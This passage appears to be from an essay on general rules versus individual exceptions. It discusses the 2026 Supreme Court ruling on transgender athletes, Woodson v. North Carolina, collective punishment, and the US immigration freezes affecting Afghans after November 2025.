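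Some boys are smaller, weaker and slower than a typical girl, but everyone, including B. P. J., agreed that states may exclude those boys without measuring them. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority on 30 June 2026, started from that concession and saw nothing in the Constitution to stop states from treating all biological males the same way. He wrote that a court should ask how well the rule fits the general problem, not whether it serves the state's aims in each case. The fit might be too loose if those aims failed to apply to "an especially large subclass".

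Kavanaugh also thought exceptions would be unworkable. Judges would have to find out what the drugs had done to each athlete, then compare that athlete's strength, speed, heart and lungs with other people's. He called this "an almost impossible task" and worried that boys who identify as male would ask for exceptions too. A mistake would also deprive another athlete of a place on the team or a medal. B. P. J., who competed while the case went on, recently won the state girls' championship in shot put.

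The science was also in dispute. Kavanaugh cited the International Olympic Committee, which found no current evidence that suppressing testosterone removes the male advantage. But he said the laws would be constitutional even if B. P. J. was right about the science.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that nobody was asking to have individual athletes compared. The exception would cover a "discrete" and easily identifiable group, defined by medical history. A short, slow boy would not qualify, because he would still have whatever advantage comes from his sex. A state could refuse the exception by showing that it would endanger the rule's aims or cost too much to administer.

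Much of the disagreement was about earlier cases. In 1979 the Court considered a New York law that let unmarried mothers, but not unmarried fathers, veto the adoption of their children. It ruled for a father who had helped raise his children, even though the law might have been fair to fathers who had never come forward. Sotomayor took this as support for exceptions. Kavanaugh thought the Court had used that father's situation only to show that the law was too broad.

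In 2001 the Court upheld a citizenship law that was stricter for fathers than for mothers. Sotomayor pointed out that fathers could satisfy that law with a simple step, such as acknowledging the child under oath. West Virginia's ban offers no such step, although the state considered transgender athletes case by case from 2016 until the ban.

Sotomayor also found it inconsistent to treat a group as large enough to threaten girls' sport but too small for the Constitution to protect. In the five years after the law passed, B. P. J. was the only transgender girl publicly known to have sought a place on a girls' team in the state. B. P. J. did not necessarily take anyone's place, since everyone who tried out for the middle school's girls' cross-country team made it. The dissenters wanted a trial court to settle the facts and took no position on whether B. P. J. would win.

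The opinions also show that a trait's immutability does little by itself to settle whether a law may classify people by it. In *Frontiero*, Brennan called sex immutable in arguing against classifying people by it. Kavanaugh quoted the same phrase to show that "sex" in Title IX means biological sex, which helped uphold a classification. In a separate opinion, Justice Thomas argued that gender dysphoria is a "mutable" mental state, and that laws classifying people by it therefore need less justification than laws classifying them by race or sex.

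On the invented figures above, exceptions are worthwhile if few people ask for them and officials can judge the requests reliably. The dissenters described a narrow group that officials could identify from medical records. The majority worried that the number of requests might grow and that one exception would lead to another. The two sides also disagreed about whether the rule is wrong for anyone. If athletes with B. P. J.'s history keep a physical advantage, equity gives no reason for an exception. Otherwise, the rule is wrong about the same few people every season.

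The ruling allows states to have such a rule but doesn't require one. The Court left open whether schools may let transgender girls play on girls' teams, which is the subject of other lawsuits.

### Mandatory death sentences

Criminal law consists of general rules, and some of them, such as "everyone who steals is guilty of theft", fairly condemn a whole group. But we can't tell from a rule like this how guilty each thief is.

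The U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) concerned a rule that ignored such differences. Four men robbed a shop in North Carolina, and one of them shot the cashier dead. According to the prosecution's witnesses, James Woodson had been drinking heavily that day. Luby Waxton hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him sober up and come along. Woodson sat in the car with a rifle as a lookout while Waxton and Leonard Tucker went inside. Those witnesses said Waxton fired the shot, but Waxton blamed Tucker.

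Tucker and the fourth man pleaded guilty to lesser offences and testified against the others. Tucker got 20 to 30 years in prison. Woodson, who said Waxton had forced him to take part, refused to plead guilty to anything. North Carolina counted a killing during a robbery as first-degree murder, for which death was the only sentence. So Woodson, the lookout, got the same sentence as Waxton, who apparently did the shooting, and a much worse one than Tucker, who had gone into the shop.

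In 1972 the Supreme Court had objected to death sentences because juries had complete freedom to decide who should die. North Carolina adopted its rule to take that freedom away. The state's argument, much like Schauer's defence of rules, was that officials with too much discretion had made arbitrary decisions.

The Court overturned the sentences by five votes to four. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens doubted that the rule had removed discretion. For most of American history, juries had often acquitted people who were plainly guilty when a conviction carried a mandatory death sentence, and would probably do so again. Who was executed would then depend on which juries were willing to disobey the law. On the same day, the Court upheld laws in Georgia, Florida and Texas that gave juries guidance but left them a choice.

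The three justices also objected to the law's uniformity. They held that before a state executes someone, it must consider the person's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. They said North Carolina's law treated murderers as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". The other two votes came from Justices Brennan and Marshall, who opposed the death penalty in every case.

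Justice Rehnquist, who dissented, thought the history proved much less, because verdicts had to be unanimous and a single juror who disliked the death penalty could block a conviction. He also found it strange that a murderer would escape execution in North Carolina when someone convicted of an identical murder on identical evidence could be executed in Florida.

The three justices limited their rule to the death penalty, because death is final in a way that even a very long prison sentence isn't. For other sentences, they thought considering each person individually was sensible policy, but not required by the Constitution. That may be right as constitutional law, but the moral objection applies to other sentences too. If Woodson was less guilty than Waxton, giving both life in prison would still ignore the difference, just as giving every man in the militia a mark of 4.25 ignored the differences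 between them. We tolerate identical parking fines for careless and selfish drivers mainly because the fines are small and few people see them as a judgement of character.

### Making a group pay for one member's crime

Woodson had at least taken part in a robbery. Collective punishment falls on people for what someone else in their group did, even if they took no part in it. In 1942, after Czechoslovak agents killed the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich, German forces destroyed the village of Lidice and shot its men, though no one had shown that the village was involved.

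Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention was adopted in 1949 in response to practices like this. It forbids punishing protected persons for offences they did not personally commit. Protected persons are, roughly, civilians in the hands of an occupying power or an enemy state. The article also bans collective penalties, with no exception for cases where they would work.

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argues in *Collective Sanctions* (2003) that there can be a sensible reason, unrelated to collective guilt, for penalising a whole group. If the navy cancels a whole crew's shore leave, for example, all the members stand to lose, so they have a reason to stop one another from misbehaving. They are often better placed to do this than the authorities. Some lenders to the poor use the same idea. They lend to small groups of neighbours and refuse further loans to everyone in the group if one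 of them defaults. The neighbours know far more than the bank about who is likely to repay.

Borrowers in such a scheme agreed to the terms, chose their partners, and risk losing only a loan. Villagers under occupation have none of these protections, and the incentive may not work on them. Suppose an army fines each of 200 villagers £100 until somebody names a saboteur. The village loses £20,000, but each villager loses only £100. If naming the saboteur brings a risk of revenge that a villager would pay £500 to avoid, everyone will hope that somebody else speaks. The army could overcome this by raising the fine above £500 a head, so a commander who believes in the method has a reason to keep making the penalty harsher.

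The method also requires members to know something. If the saboteur came from another valley, the villagers can't name him at any price.

Levinson treats collective punishment as a way to prevent harm rather than to condemn people, and in that form it isn't absurd. But punishing people who could not have prevented the crime achieves nothing in this way. Even when it works, it makes innocent people suffer to put pressure on someone else. Burning their houses is unfair, though a small burden they agreed to, such as the risk of losing a loan, may be fair.

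### Afghans in the United States after November 2025

On 26 November 2025 a gunman shot two National Guard members near the White House, and one of them died. Prosecutors charged an Afghan who had worked with a CIA-backed unit in Afghanistan and came to the United States in 2021.

The government soon restricted immigration from Afghanistan and many other countries. According to EB5 Insights (2025), a law firm's blog, a memo of 2 December told officers at USCIS, the federal immigration agency, to stop deciding asylum applications from people of any nationality. They also had to pause most other applications, such as those for green cards and citizenship, from nationals of 19 "high-risk" countries, and review some cases already approved for nationals of those countries who had arrived since 20 January 2021. The government later extended the list to 39 countries. It also told officers to count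 an applicant's nationality as a "significant negative factor", according to ARLnow's law column *USCIS adjudication freezes melted by federal judge* (2026).

The government presented these policies as a way to prevent harm, not as punishment. USCIS's *Court Order on Hold Policies* (2026) says that they rested on a presidential proclamation about terrorism and public safety. The proclamation, issued in June 2025, before the shooting, stated that Afghanistan under the Taliban had no reliable authority to issue passports and no proper way of screening people.

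Officials' inability to check applicants' documents is a better reason for a group-wide rule than the shooting itself, because it means they know less about each applicant, however innocent. More than 100,000 Afghans have come to the United States since 2021, and we learn very little about a group that large from one gunman. Even if officials had overlooked 100 people as dangerous as he was, more than 99.9% of the group would not be that dangerous.

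A small risk of murder can still justify extra checks, such as a second interview, that may reveal something about the applicant. But a freeze delays an interpreter who worked with American troops for as long as it delays an impostor, and reveals nothing about them. Levinson's argument does not justify the freeze either, because an Afghan grocer in California had no way to watch a stranger in another state. A Haitian nurse was even less able to do so, and the government did not claim that they could.

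Critics include many American veterans who served with Afghans. *The Ongoing Betrayal of Our Afghan Allies* (Segers, 2026) describes tens of thousands of Afghans as stuck in legal limbo. *Veterans and Afghan allies march on Capitol Hill* (Tubman, 2026) reports that veterans and Afghans who had served beside them marched on Veterans Day to ask Congress to block deportations.

On 5 June 2026 a federal judge in Rhode Island, John McConnell, struck down four of the policies. According to MyAttorneyUSA's *Stuck Waiting*, another law firm's article, he said that the applicants shared the "happenstance of their birth", and found that national security was a pretext. ABC News' *Judge says Trump admin illegally paused immigration benefits due to 'anti-immigrant animus'* (2026) reports that he also found hostility to immigrants behind the pause. His remark about birth sounds like the control argument,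 but the legal grounds were narrower. The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island (2026) later summarised its ruling as finding the policies contrary to law and "arbitrary and capricious" under the statute that governs federal agencies. The judge did not hold that a government may never treat people differently by nationality, which immigration law does routinely.

USCIS said it strongly disagreed with the ruling but would obey it, and the government appealed. Manifest Law's *District Court Vacates USCIS Policies* (2026) reports that the appeal court let the agency resume re-examining approved cases in the meantime but refused to revive the other policies. Re-examination at least ends in a decision about each person, though it also reopens cases that people thought they had won. In a separate case, a judge in California ordered a preliminary halt to the holds on 24 August. According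 to a USCIS notice, that order covers people from the 39 countries and the Palestinian Authority whose applications were still pending.

These rulings left the restrictions on entering the country in place. *Afghan Immigrants Still Face US Visa Delays After Court Ruling* (Rahmati, 2026) reports that Afghans were still waiting for immigrant visas in October, even after a court struck down a separate measure that covered 75 countries. *Afghan allies get 9-month reprieve* (Tubman, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 Afghan allies are living in a camp in Qatar, and that the government agreed in September to keep the camp open for nine more months.

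Afghans already in the United States may also have to leave. Rahmati (2026) reported in *AfghanEvac Warns US Could Resume Deportations of Afghans* that AfghanEvac, a group that helps Afghans resettle, had warned that deportations could resume after 16 November. The day after that report, Rahmati (2026) wrote in *US Congressman Urges Protection for Afghans* that Congressman Jared Golden was backing a bill to restore temporary protection for thousands of Afghans who had helped American forces.
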